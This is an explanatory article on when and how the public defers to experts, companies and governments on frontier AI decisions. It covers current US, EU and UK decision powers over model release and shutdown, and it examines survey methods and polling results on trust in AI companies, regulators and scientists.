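# Public deference to experts and institutions on frontier AI decisions

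## What deference is, and who decides on frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States. Hardly anyone outside those companies and a few government laboratories can test a new model's abilities. Everyone else must either rely on someone who can, or claim a say without having tested the model. Researchers of public deference study when people rely on others this way, whom they choose, and how much they let them decide.

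Deference means accepting another's judgement or decision in place of one's own because of who made it. A patient who had meant to skip her antibiotics, but takes them because her doctor told her to, defers to the doctor. One can test for deference by keeping the advice the same and changing the adviser. This patient would not have taken the antibiotics if a neighbour had given her the same advice.

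Trust, approval, compliance and indifference can all look like deference from outside. Trust is the expectation that a person or body is competent and well-intentioned. It need not include letting them decide, since a car owner may think her mechanic skilled and honest and still insist on approving every repair. Approval depends on the content of a decision, so a diner who likes every course on a set menu would like it just as well if the waiter had chosen it instead of the chef. A driver who thinks a speed limit absurd but keeps to it for fear of a fine is only complying. A flatmate who lets the others choose the colour of the hallway because he doesn't care is indifferent. When a pollster knows only that someone hasn't objected, any of these could be the reason.

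Deferring on a question of fact also differs from deferring on a decision. How likely a model is to help somebody break into a hospital's network is a question of fact, though a hard one, and people who have tested the model can answer it better than people who haven't. Whether the company should release the model is a decision that depends partly on the facts, but also on how much risk is worth taking and who should bear it, and a testing laboratory has no special knowledge of that. Someone can accept an engineer's estimate that the chance of serious harm is one in a thousand and still think that is too high. People can also defer on a decision without deferring on the facts, as football players do when they accept a referee's ruling even though they are sure the referee saw the foul wrongly.

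### Who makes the decisions

Five decisions matter most here: whether to train a more capable model, whether to release it, whether to pause work on it or withdraw it, where to set safety thresholds, and whether armed forces may use the model. A safety threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer must add protections or stop.

Companies do not need government permission to train a more capable model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers but does not require them to apply for a licence. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI.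 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focuses on this gap.

On paper, the developer also decides whether to release a model. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. They may also decline, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers do. In the EU, a developer can release a model once it has met the Act's duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and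 proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, though the text of the Act does not require evaluation by third parties. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body but not a regulator, tests models that companies choose to share with it. A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that existing regulations apply to AI "at the point of use" (exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief), so they largely do not cover the model itself.

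American practice has moved furthest from the written rules in decisions to pause a model. Ten days after the order, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed both the facts and the decision. It argued that the reported way round Fable's safeguards had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also denied that such a finding justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people had access to. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little to go on except the standing of the two parties. The Commerce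 Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Meanwhile OpenAI had limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these episodes as a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The organisation is a progressive advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events is not in dispute, and OpenAI would have had reason to agree to the request after seeing its competitor lose two products only two weeks earlier. It is less clear whether a court would uphold an explicit licensing requirement. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the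 administration would need authority under either an existing statute or a new one.

The European Commission has a clearer power under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, which lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. British ministers have no equivalent power to restrict or halt deployment. The Commons committee listed this among ten gaps, five weeks after the government announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). American states have moved away from shutdown requirements. A 2024 California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills it examined from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

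Developers still mostly set their own safety thresholds. California and New York require the largest developers to write and publish a safety framework. The state bills define the catastrophes it must address, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but the company decides at what point it will act. Illinois's S.B. 315 would also require evaluation by a third party. It was still awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with a similar draft federal law. The NSA's classified threshold only determines which models qualify for the voluntary review. EU law also relies on frameworks that developers write, but it covers additional risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. British law does not define an acceptable level of risk. The Commons committee wants the government to define one, accountable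 to Parliament and informed by researchers, so that experts supply the facts and politicians make the decision.

Governments decide on military use, though a developer can try to bargain over the terms. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs American national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to ensure the systems they adopt are controllable and lawful. Anthropic tried to negotiate its contract for AI services on classified systems. According to the Center for American Progress, the government punished the company for doing so, and the administration has fought in federal courts to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so each member state decides for its own forces. In Britain, ministers decide through the Ministry of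 Defence.

Much of the argument over these arrangements concerns legitimacy, which can be perceived or normative. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to decide, which polls can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether the body actually has that right, which is a moral question. Anthropic made a normative claim when it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Most Americans might still have thought the June directive was proper, or never have heard of it.

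The White House finalised its review framework in August 2026. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release it. The framework was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers. Members of the public cannot approve of rules they have not seen, so their options are to defer to the officials who wrote them, object to the secrecy, or pay no attention.

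### How researchers measure deference

Researchers have four main ways of finding out which of these people do, and each method captures something slightly different.

The simplest measure is the trust rating, in which a pollster asks how much confidence people have in a named body. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2023 only 18% of British adults had confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. A trust rating doesn't show whether people defer, for the reason the car owner example illustrates.

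Pollsters can instead ask who should decide. In an international survey from October 2022, which Dreksler and colleagues also cite, 67% of respondents thought that government and existing regulators should regulate AI applications. The shares were 67% for an independent AI regulator, 64% for industry, and 70% for some form of shared regulation. These add up to far more than 100%, so many people must have endorsed several bodies. Such answers are closer to deference than trust ratings are, but they don't show what respondents would do if a body they endorsed ruled against them.

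An attitude scale consists of several statements on one theme. Respondents mark how far they agree with each, usually from 1 to 5. The researcher checks that the answers tend to rise and fall together, then averages them. The average depends less on the wording of any one statement than the answer to a single question would. The best-known scale in this field measures deference to scientific authority, the belief that scientists rather than the public should decide how science is used. It measures a general disposition, which may or may not carry over to a decision about a particular AI model.

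In the fourth method, the conjoint experiment, each respondent chooses between two proposals shown side by side, usually several times. A computer varies the proposals' features at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. One such experiment has compared rules for AI in seven countries.

Suppose the proposals have just two features: who writes the safety rules (the company or the government) and whether an outside laboratory must test the model. That gives four possible proposals. Suppose each appears equally often, and respondents choose them at these invented rates:

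| Who writes the rules | No outside test | Outside test | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Government | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| Marginal mean | 35% | 65% | 50% |

The marginal mean of a feature is the average rate at which people choose proposals that have it. For government rules it is (45 + 75) / 2 = 60%, and for an outside test it is (55 + 75) / 2 = 65%. Since respondents must pick one of every two proposals, the overall average is 50%. A feature with a marginal mean near 50% therefore has little effect on whether people choose a proposal.

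The 60% is an average across proposals that also differed in other ways, so it is not the share of people who want the government in charge. In this example, people chose company rules with an outside test more often (55%) than government rules without one (45%). A plain question about companies and governments would not have shown this. The 60% also depends on what else the researcher put into the proposals.

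### Three problems with the answers

People answer survey questions about issues they have never considered. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Few respondents are likely to have thought about who should set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and many will form an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Such answers can shift easily, and they do not show what people would do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues stress that people's thoughts about something differ from their feelings about it, and that neither translates directly into action.

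The wording of a survey question can change which task people are asked about. Developing an AI system, operating it and overseeing it are different jobs, and a person may sensibly want a company to do the first, a hospital the second and a public agency the third. A question about whom people trust "with AI" mixes all three. In the figures above, 18% had confidence in technology companies to *develop* AI responsibly, while 64% thought industry should help *regulate* it. The two surveys covered different populations in different years, so the gap does not measure the effect of wording alone, but each figure, quoted by itself, would give a very different impression of how far people are willing to leave AI to companies.

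Finally, the companies, governments and campaign groups that commission polls on AI have interests of their own, and they choose both the questions and which results to publicise. In a July 2023 poll from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter rules, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. The finding may well be right, since other surveys also show little confidence in companies. But some people will agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, so the opposite statement would probably have drawn some agreement too. It helps to know who paid for a poll, to read the question in full, and to see whether a sponsor with the opposite interest got a similar answer.

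## Whom people name when asked who should decide

Two American surveys from 2025, conducted about six months apart, each asked 2,000 adults who should be in charge of the most advanced AI systems. Respondents most often chose scientific organisations in one survey and "none of the above" in the other. The answer options differed so much that both results could be true of the same public.

### Scientific organisations first, companies fourth

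The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published the later survey. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed people online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described two kinds of system to them. "Expert-level AI" would work on its own and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental work. The firm then asked who should decide whether and how to develop each kind.

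In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents' top three choices for both expert-level and superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing the technology came fourth, although the respondents who knew least about AI put them first. The sponsor's summary, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), puts national agencies "a very close second" to the international scientific bodies and reports that around half of adults favoured either international or independent scientific organisations.

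That "half" depends on how one groups the answers. Scientific organisations had two entries on the list and reached half only when these were combined, while national agencies had one entry and nearly matched the more popular of the two. Grouping the answers differently, say into national and international bodies, could have produced another headline from the same data. The scientific bodies also had the advantage that each respondent could imagine a good example of one. Respondents know real AI companies and federal agencies, including their lawsuits and scandals, but no international scientific organisation has the power to decide whether a company may develop a model, so people who chose one were choosing a type of body.

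The introduction to the questions may also have affected the answers. Bryson Gillette described both sides, telling respondents that proponents of superhuman AI expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. But it also told them that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. If the firm asked the questions in the order it presents the results, respondents had also just considered human extinction and loss of control as reasons not to build such systems. People in that frame of mind may be less willing than usual to leave the decision to a company.

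On 22 October 2025, three days after the institute published the results, its leaders were promoting an open letter against the race to build superintelligence. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) quotes its co-founder Anthony Aguirre, who called the companies' path "wildly out of step with what the public wants". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, wrote on the institute's behalf that no one should develop superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. Hardin added that "a new poll" had shown this support to be lacking. The institute's campaign doesn't make the ranking false, but it is a reason to look for the same ranking in surveys by people with less at stake.

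### What "none of the above" meant

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran the earlier survey on its standing panel of respondents in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results. Respondents first rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was that "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation, should monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Of these, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% chose the maximum of 10. The 48% is better evidence of strong feeling, because a 6 is a lukewarm answer and few people would object to a responsible body checking that something is safe.

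The next question was whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. They had to pick one of seven answers:

- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, with moderate support for private firms and the US government.

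Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one, and conclude that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences. Respondents could also have meant the answer literally. A person who trusts no government, company or mixture of the two has a clear opinion, and "none of the above" is the only answer on the list that expresses it.

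There is good evidence for the researchers' reading. The list had no "don't know" option, so undecided people had to pick another answer. The people who favoured "none of the above" also resemble those who said "not sure" in another survey. In the RAND data, women and people with household incomes under $50,000 were more likely than men and richer people to choose "none of the above" over a public-private partnership. A 50-state survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and offered "not sure" as an answer. About a third of respondents chose it. The share was 37% among those with incomes below $30,000 and 26% among those with incomes above $100,000, and it was slightly higher among women than men.

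Another pattern in the RAND data suggests that choosing "none of the above" reflects a lack of interest. Respondents who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose every other answer over "none of the above", even "a foreign government" and "no oversight necessary". Caring about American leadership is unlikely to make people favor a foreign government, so a more likely explanation is that people who care about one AI question tend to have views on others.

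But a lack of opinion cannot easily explain everyone's answer. In a 2018 American survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did offer "I don't know" when they asked how much confidence people had in various bodies to manage AI in the public interest. According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, 13% said they didn't know how much confidence they had in the federal government, while 60% had little or none. Many of those 60% may have trusted some other body, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have chosen "none of the above". The results do show that distrust can be far more common than indecision when people can express both.

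The Future of Life Institute's survey also found outright distrust. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, about one in five trusted no one. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, many of whom may have had no view. But it was also 30% among those most concerned about AI's long-term effects, and 26% among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can do, for whom ignorance is a poor explanation.

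RAND's list also pushed two other groups towards "none of the above". It contained no scientific organisation and no non-profit, though the researchers had just named a non-profit as an example of a responsible overseer. A respondent who wanted scientists in charge, as around half did in the Future of Life Institute's survey, could choose a partnership and hope it included scientists, or reject the whole list. People who think nobody should run such systems could hardly choose who should "manage and operate them". Bryson Gillette found that 30% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed.

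"None of the above" probably combines indecision, distrust, a wish for some missing institution and opposition to the technology. Indecision may well be the largest part, but we can't tell from the survey how large it is. Sargent and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that Americans' preferred forms of governance are multinational and public-private partnerships, because that is true only of the people who named a form of governance. A new survey could easily settle much of this by offering "I don't know", "I would trust none of them" and "some other body" as separate answers.

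### Who turns to multinational bodies

Sargent and colleagues also tested how the choice varied with people's other views. They used a multinomial logit regression, a standard method for explaining a choice among several unordered answers. The method takes one answer as a reference, here "none of the above", and estimates how the odds of each other answer against it change with each factor. The odds are just one share divided by another. For the multinational partnership, the model is

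ln(share choosing the partnership ÷ share choosing "none of the above") = constant + 0.208 × concern + terms for the other factors

where "concern" is the respondent's rating of how important monitoring is. The other factors are age group, income, sex and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI. Because the left side is a logarithm, each extra point of concern multiplies the odds by e^0.208, or about 1.23. Five extra points multiply them by 1.23 five times over, which gives about 2.8. The same calculation for every answer looks like this:

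| Answer, against "none of the above" | Coefficient on concern | Effect on odds, one point | Effect on odds, five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 0.208 | × 1.23 | × 2.83 |
| US government | 0.111 | × 1.12 | × 1.74 |
| Public-private partnership | 0.023 | × 1.02 | × 1.12 |
| Private firms | −0.097 | × 0.91 | × 0.62 |
| No oversight necessary | −0.314 | × 0.73 | × 0.21 |
| Foreign government | −0.369 | × 0.69 | × 0.16 |

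The coefficient for public-private partnerships is too small to distinguish from zero. The others are statistically significant, though those for private firms and the US government only just meet the usual standard.

Odds are easy to misread as shares. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among people who rated monitoring at 5, 10% chose the multinational partnership and 30% chose "none of the above". The odds are 10/30, or 0.33. Among otherwise similar people who rated it at 10, the odds would be 0.33 × 2.83, or about 0.94. The two shares in that group might be 28% and 30%, which would make "none of the above" equally popular in both groups, or 19% and 20%, which would make it a third less popular among those who rated monitoring at 10. The regression coefficient is the same either way, so we can't tell from it whether people who care about safety are more or less likely to reject every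 option.

The negative coefficient for private firms means that more worried people had lower odds of choosing companies over "none of the above." It doesn't prove that "none of the above" expressed distrust. Worried people may have chosen it in protest instead of companies, but the odds would also fall if they chose both answers less often and the drop was proportionally larger for companies.

Comparing two named answers with each other avoids this problem, because subtracting one coefficient from the other removes the reference answer. For a multinational partnership against private firms, the difference is 0.208 − (−0.097) = 0.305 per point, which multiplies the odds by about 1.36, or 4.6 over five points. People who care more about monitoring are therefore more likely to prefer a multinational body to private firms, whatever "none of the above" meant to the people who chose it. This is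 an association in a single survey, and it doesn't show that making people more worried would change their choice.

Support for multinational bodies may also be shallow. In the same survey, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, which RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* presents as a resounding endorsement of the race with other countries. Respondents who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to favour the US government and private firms, but no more likely than others to favour multinational partnerships. The question did not mention that a partnership might have the power to overrule the US government. Fathom, which promotes its own ideas for overseeing AI, reports in *AI Governance* that Americans' support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities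 in all areas) drops sharply when the question makes clear that the US would give up control.

### Trust in company leaders

People give much clearer answers when asked about the leaders of AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll report published on 30 September 2026, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in them, with 45% answering none at all and 29% "not so much". Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac has no campaign on AI to support, yet it found nearly as much distrust as the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll did.

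In the poll, 98% of respondents said whether they trusted the AI industry's leaders. By comparison, 13% gave no opinion when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. Few Americans now seem undecided about the industry's leaders, whatever kept RAND's respondents from choosing an institution. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which could have made the answers harsher than usual.

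YouGov asked Americans a similar question on 13 November 2026, in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). The words "in general" make it a question about character. Neither YouGov nor Quinnipiac asked who should make decisions, or offered an alternative to the leaders. A person can distrust an AI executive and still prefer that the executive's engineers, rather than a congressional committee, decide whether a model is ready.

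CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 young Americans whether they trusted each of nine prominent AI industry figures to act responsibly. Most respondents distrusted each of them (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, Euronews). Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 65% distrusting him, and Palantir's Alex Karp did worst, with 81%. TechSpot reports that 19% trusted Karp. Those two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who had never heard of him. Many of them were probably counted in the 81%, so Karp may have come last partly because he is less well known.

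People can distrust AI companies' leaders and still like their products. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans' most positive associations with AI companies are access to information and scientific research. Heavy use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its users would leave safety decisions to the company that makes it.

### Trust in one's own government

If people distrust companies, they might be expected to turn to the state. Whether they do depends a great deal on the country. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI reproduces the results. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last:

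| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| India | 65% |
| Average of all 30 countries | 54% |
| Germany | 49% |
| France | 42% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

Southeast Asian countries had the highest trust, and people there are also among the most optimistic about AI. Some of their trust may therefore reflect a belief that there is little to fear rather than confidence that officials would handle a serious risk well. Respondents may also overstate their trust in countries where criticising the government is risky. Even so, American trust is unusually low, so American rankings of institutions are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. A government agency that ranks second to scientists in the United States might easily rank first in Singapore.

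Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 2025. Its *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% of American adults trusted the US "a lot or some" to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. The 44% is 13 percentage points higher than the Ipsos figure, a large difference for two surveys taken in the same year. Ipsos asked about the government and Pew about the country, which may bring to mind the courts, the states and American know-how as well as the people in office. Ipsos's "responsibly" is also more about motives than Pew's "effectively", and Pew counted people with only "some" trust as trusting. The two pollsters also recruited different people, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from wording.

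In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 43% trusted the EU. Trust in the EU varied within Europe, with Germany and the Netherlands among the most trusting countries and Greece and Italy among the least.

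### How well the ranking holds up

The list of answers offered affects the results most. People who can endorse several arrangements tend to endorse them all. In research by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, majorities favoured government regulation, company collaboration on shared rules, independent expert testing and multilateral cooperation. When people can choose only one, small differences in support produce a ranking. Leaving out scientific organisations, as RAND did, removes what may have been the most popular option. A "don't know" option also affects the results. In the 2018 survey, 42% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI, compared with 38% for non-government scientific organisations and 27% for the federal government. But 21% said "I don't know" about the scientific organisations, against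 13% for the companies. Among people who gave an opinion, the two were level at about 48%, so the scientific organisations trailed only because fewer people knew them well enough to give one.

In the same survey, conducted in 2018, technology companies had the highest rating of any body on the list for managing AI. American adults seem unlikely to put them first in 2026. The survey predates ChatGPT, and GovAI's questionnaire still described OpenAI as a non-profit. Subtracting Quinnipiac's 24% from the 2018 figure of 42% would not measure the fall in trust, because Quinnipiac asked about leaders and GovAI asked about companies managing AI in the public interest.

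Another organisation besides the Future of Life Institute has found strong support for independent experts. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that Americans in both parties trusted them to create safeguards, while trust in government and industry to regulate AI had stalled. Fathom also has an interest in the result, which it used to argue for new governance frameworks that would bring different groups together, so the two sponsors' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would be. The CNBC poll of young Americans had no such sponsor, and only 36% of respondents thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI. That is substantial support, but less than the half that the institute reported for scientific organisations.

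In recent surveys, Americans widely distrust company leaders regardless of how the question is worded or who funds the survey, while independent experts or scientists do well when they are listed as an option. Support for government is much less certain. National agencies nearly tied for first place in the Future of Life Institute's survey, yet Ipsos found that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Both results can be right because only the first survey question compared government with the alternatives, and people who distrust their government may still prefer it to a company. Support for international bodies is the least secure, because it falls when people hear what their own country would have to give up.

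## How people judge experts whose work they cannot check

People who can't tell whether an AI model is safe can still judge the experts who say it is, much as they do when choosing a surgeon or babysitter. They can consider whether the experts seem competent, cautious, and honest enough to admit that a test went badly. They can also judge value similarity, which is the perception that an expert or institution shares one's own values.

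### When trust stands in for knowledge

In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 people to judge the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge. Trust correlated strongly with perceived risks and benefits for hazards participants said they knew little about, but not significantly for those they said they knew a lot about. The researchers concluded that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge of their own.

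Participants also tended to rate dangerous things as less useful, though the two need not go together (chemotherapy is both dangerous and useful). This link weakened when the researchers controlled for trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that risk and benefit ratings correlate at −0.5, trust and risk at −0.6, and trust and benefit at 0.6. With trust held constant, the correlation between risk and benefit is

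(−0.5 − (−0.6 × 0.6)) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = −0.14 ÷ 0.64 ≈ −0.22

Trust would then account for more than half of the original link, because people who trust the authorities see a technology as both safer and more useful. If AI works the same way, distrust of the people building it may make the public expect less benefit from it as well as fear it more.

The study is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It sampled 91 students at an American university. In a sample that size, a correlation below about 0.2 would not be statistically significant, so trust may still have mattered a little for familiar hazards. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and those ratings may be inaccurate. Finally, people could have trusted the authorities because the hazard already seemed harmless, rather than the other way around.

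The word "trust" also poses a difficulty. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, defined social trust as "the willingness to rely on" those responsible for managing a technology. This is close to deference, and more than a good opinion of the people in charge. Siegrist (2021), reviewing the field in *Trust and Risk Perception*, noted that researchers have often questioned how important trust is, and argued that the form of trust people rely on in a given situation also matters.

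People may substitute deference to scientific authority, as well as trust, for knowledge. Someone who knows little about genetically modified crops could accept them because she thinks scientists should make such choices. Education might strengthen that belief, which might in turn raise her trust in the institutions promoting the crops. A single survey could show whether education, deference and trust are correlated, but not which came first.

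### How Americans rate AI scientists

The best evidence on AI comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked Americans to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on the same 13 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements measure five factors:

- credibility, which includes competence and trustworthiness
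- prudence, which includes avoiding unintended consequences
- freedom from bias
- self-correction, such as catching mistakes and preventing fraud
- benefit to the respondent and the country

The respondents belonged to a national panel recruited by random sampling. In November 2023, 1,538 of them rated climate science. Another 1,555 people rated AI science and science in general in February 2024, and 1,716 did so in February 2025. A higher score is more favourable in every row below, including those for negatively worded statements. The gap is between AI scientists and scientists in general.

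| Statement about | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Gap | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 | 3.62 |
| Benefit to me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 3.29 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 | 2.99 |
| Benefit to the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Bias in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 | 3.31 |
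| Overcoming bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 | 3.08 |
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 | 3.83 |
| Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 | 3.22 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 | 3.12 |
| Taking responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 | 2.90 |
| Preventing fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 3.19 |
| Feeling superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Americans rate AI scientists well above the scale's midpoint of 3 on competence, only a little below other scientists. They rate them at the midpoint on trustworthiness and clearly below it on shared values. Demonstrating more skill would therefore do little to improve AI scientists' standing, because people doubt their skill less than their trustworthiness or values.

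AI scientists' scores on caution are mixed. They do worst of all on unintended consequences but are almost level with scientists in general on cutting corners. People seem to expect trouble from the work itself, even if the researchers do it about as carefully as other scientists. Climate scientists score slightly lower than AI scientists on personal benefit but far higher on trustworthiness, so a lack of benefits does not explain the low trust in AI scientists.

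Familiarity has not so far improved overall ratings of AI science, which did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025. The score for personal benefit rose from 3.15 to 3.34, while the score for trustworthiness went from 2.99 to 2.97.

"AI scientists" is a vague label, though. Respondents may picture someone at a university when asked about scientists in general, but a technology company or its chief executive when asked about AI scientists. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how people view the scientists' employers. This explanation fits the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which people trusted university AI researchers most for guidance on AI safety.

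Political ideology made little difference to how Americans rated AI scientists, though it divides them sharply over other scientists. Liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale, and science in general 0.85 points higher. For AI science the difference was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Walter and colleagues found that ideology alone predicted 31% of the variation in people's ratings of climate science, 17% for science in general in 2025, and 2% for AI science that year, down from 7% in 2024.

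The researchers conclude that AI had not yet become politicised. But many respondents may have had no settled view of AI scientists, in which case nothing would predict their answers well. Some of the other results suggest this. Ideology and media habits together explained 49% of the variation for climate science but only 7% for AI science in 2025. The five factors and ideology explained 61% of the variation in support for federal funding of climate science, and 20% for AI. Opinions that other factors predict poorly are probably easier to change than firm ones, so the low figure for ideology may not last.

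An experiment on climate science shows how value similarity affects people's judgments of experts once they have taken sides. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes it in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs of supposed authors with strong academic credentials, and varied whether each author called global warming a high or a low risk. They asked whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% said yes when the author called the risk high and 51% when the author called it low. Among people with hierarchical and individualist values, 23% said yes when the author called the risk high and 86% when the author called it low. The credentials were equally strong whichever position the author took, so people were judging the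 author's expertise by the conclusion.

Anderson treats this as an obstacle to judging experts accurately, and it is one on questions of fact. An engineer who votes differently can still correctly measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack. But Anderson also writes that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements, and someone who thinks AI scientists don't share his values has a decent reason not to let them decide how much risk he should bear.

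### What knowledge does

If trust fills in for missing knowledge, people who know more about AI might be expected to rely less on anyone. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives a different picture. Bryson Gillette, which ran it, tested respondents on 16 statements about what AI can already do. It put 24% of them in a high-scoring group (12 or more correct), 61% in a moderate one and 15% in a low one (7 or fewer). The three groups disagreed about who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI:

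| Test score | First and second choice, expert-level AI | First and second choice, superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| High | International scientific bodies; independent scientific bodies | International scientific bodies; independent scientific bodies |
| Moderate | International scientific bodies; national regulators | National regulators; international scientific bodies |
| Low | AI companies; international scientific bodies | AI companies; national regulators |

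So the people who knew most still named experts, but not those employed by developers. This doesn't contradict Siegrist and Cvetkovich, who found a weaker link between trust and risk judgements among people who felt knowledgeable. The researchers did not ask whom those people would put in charge.
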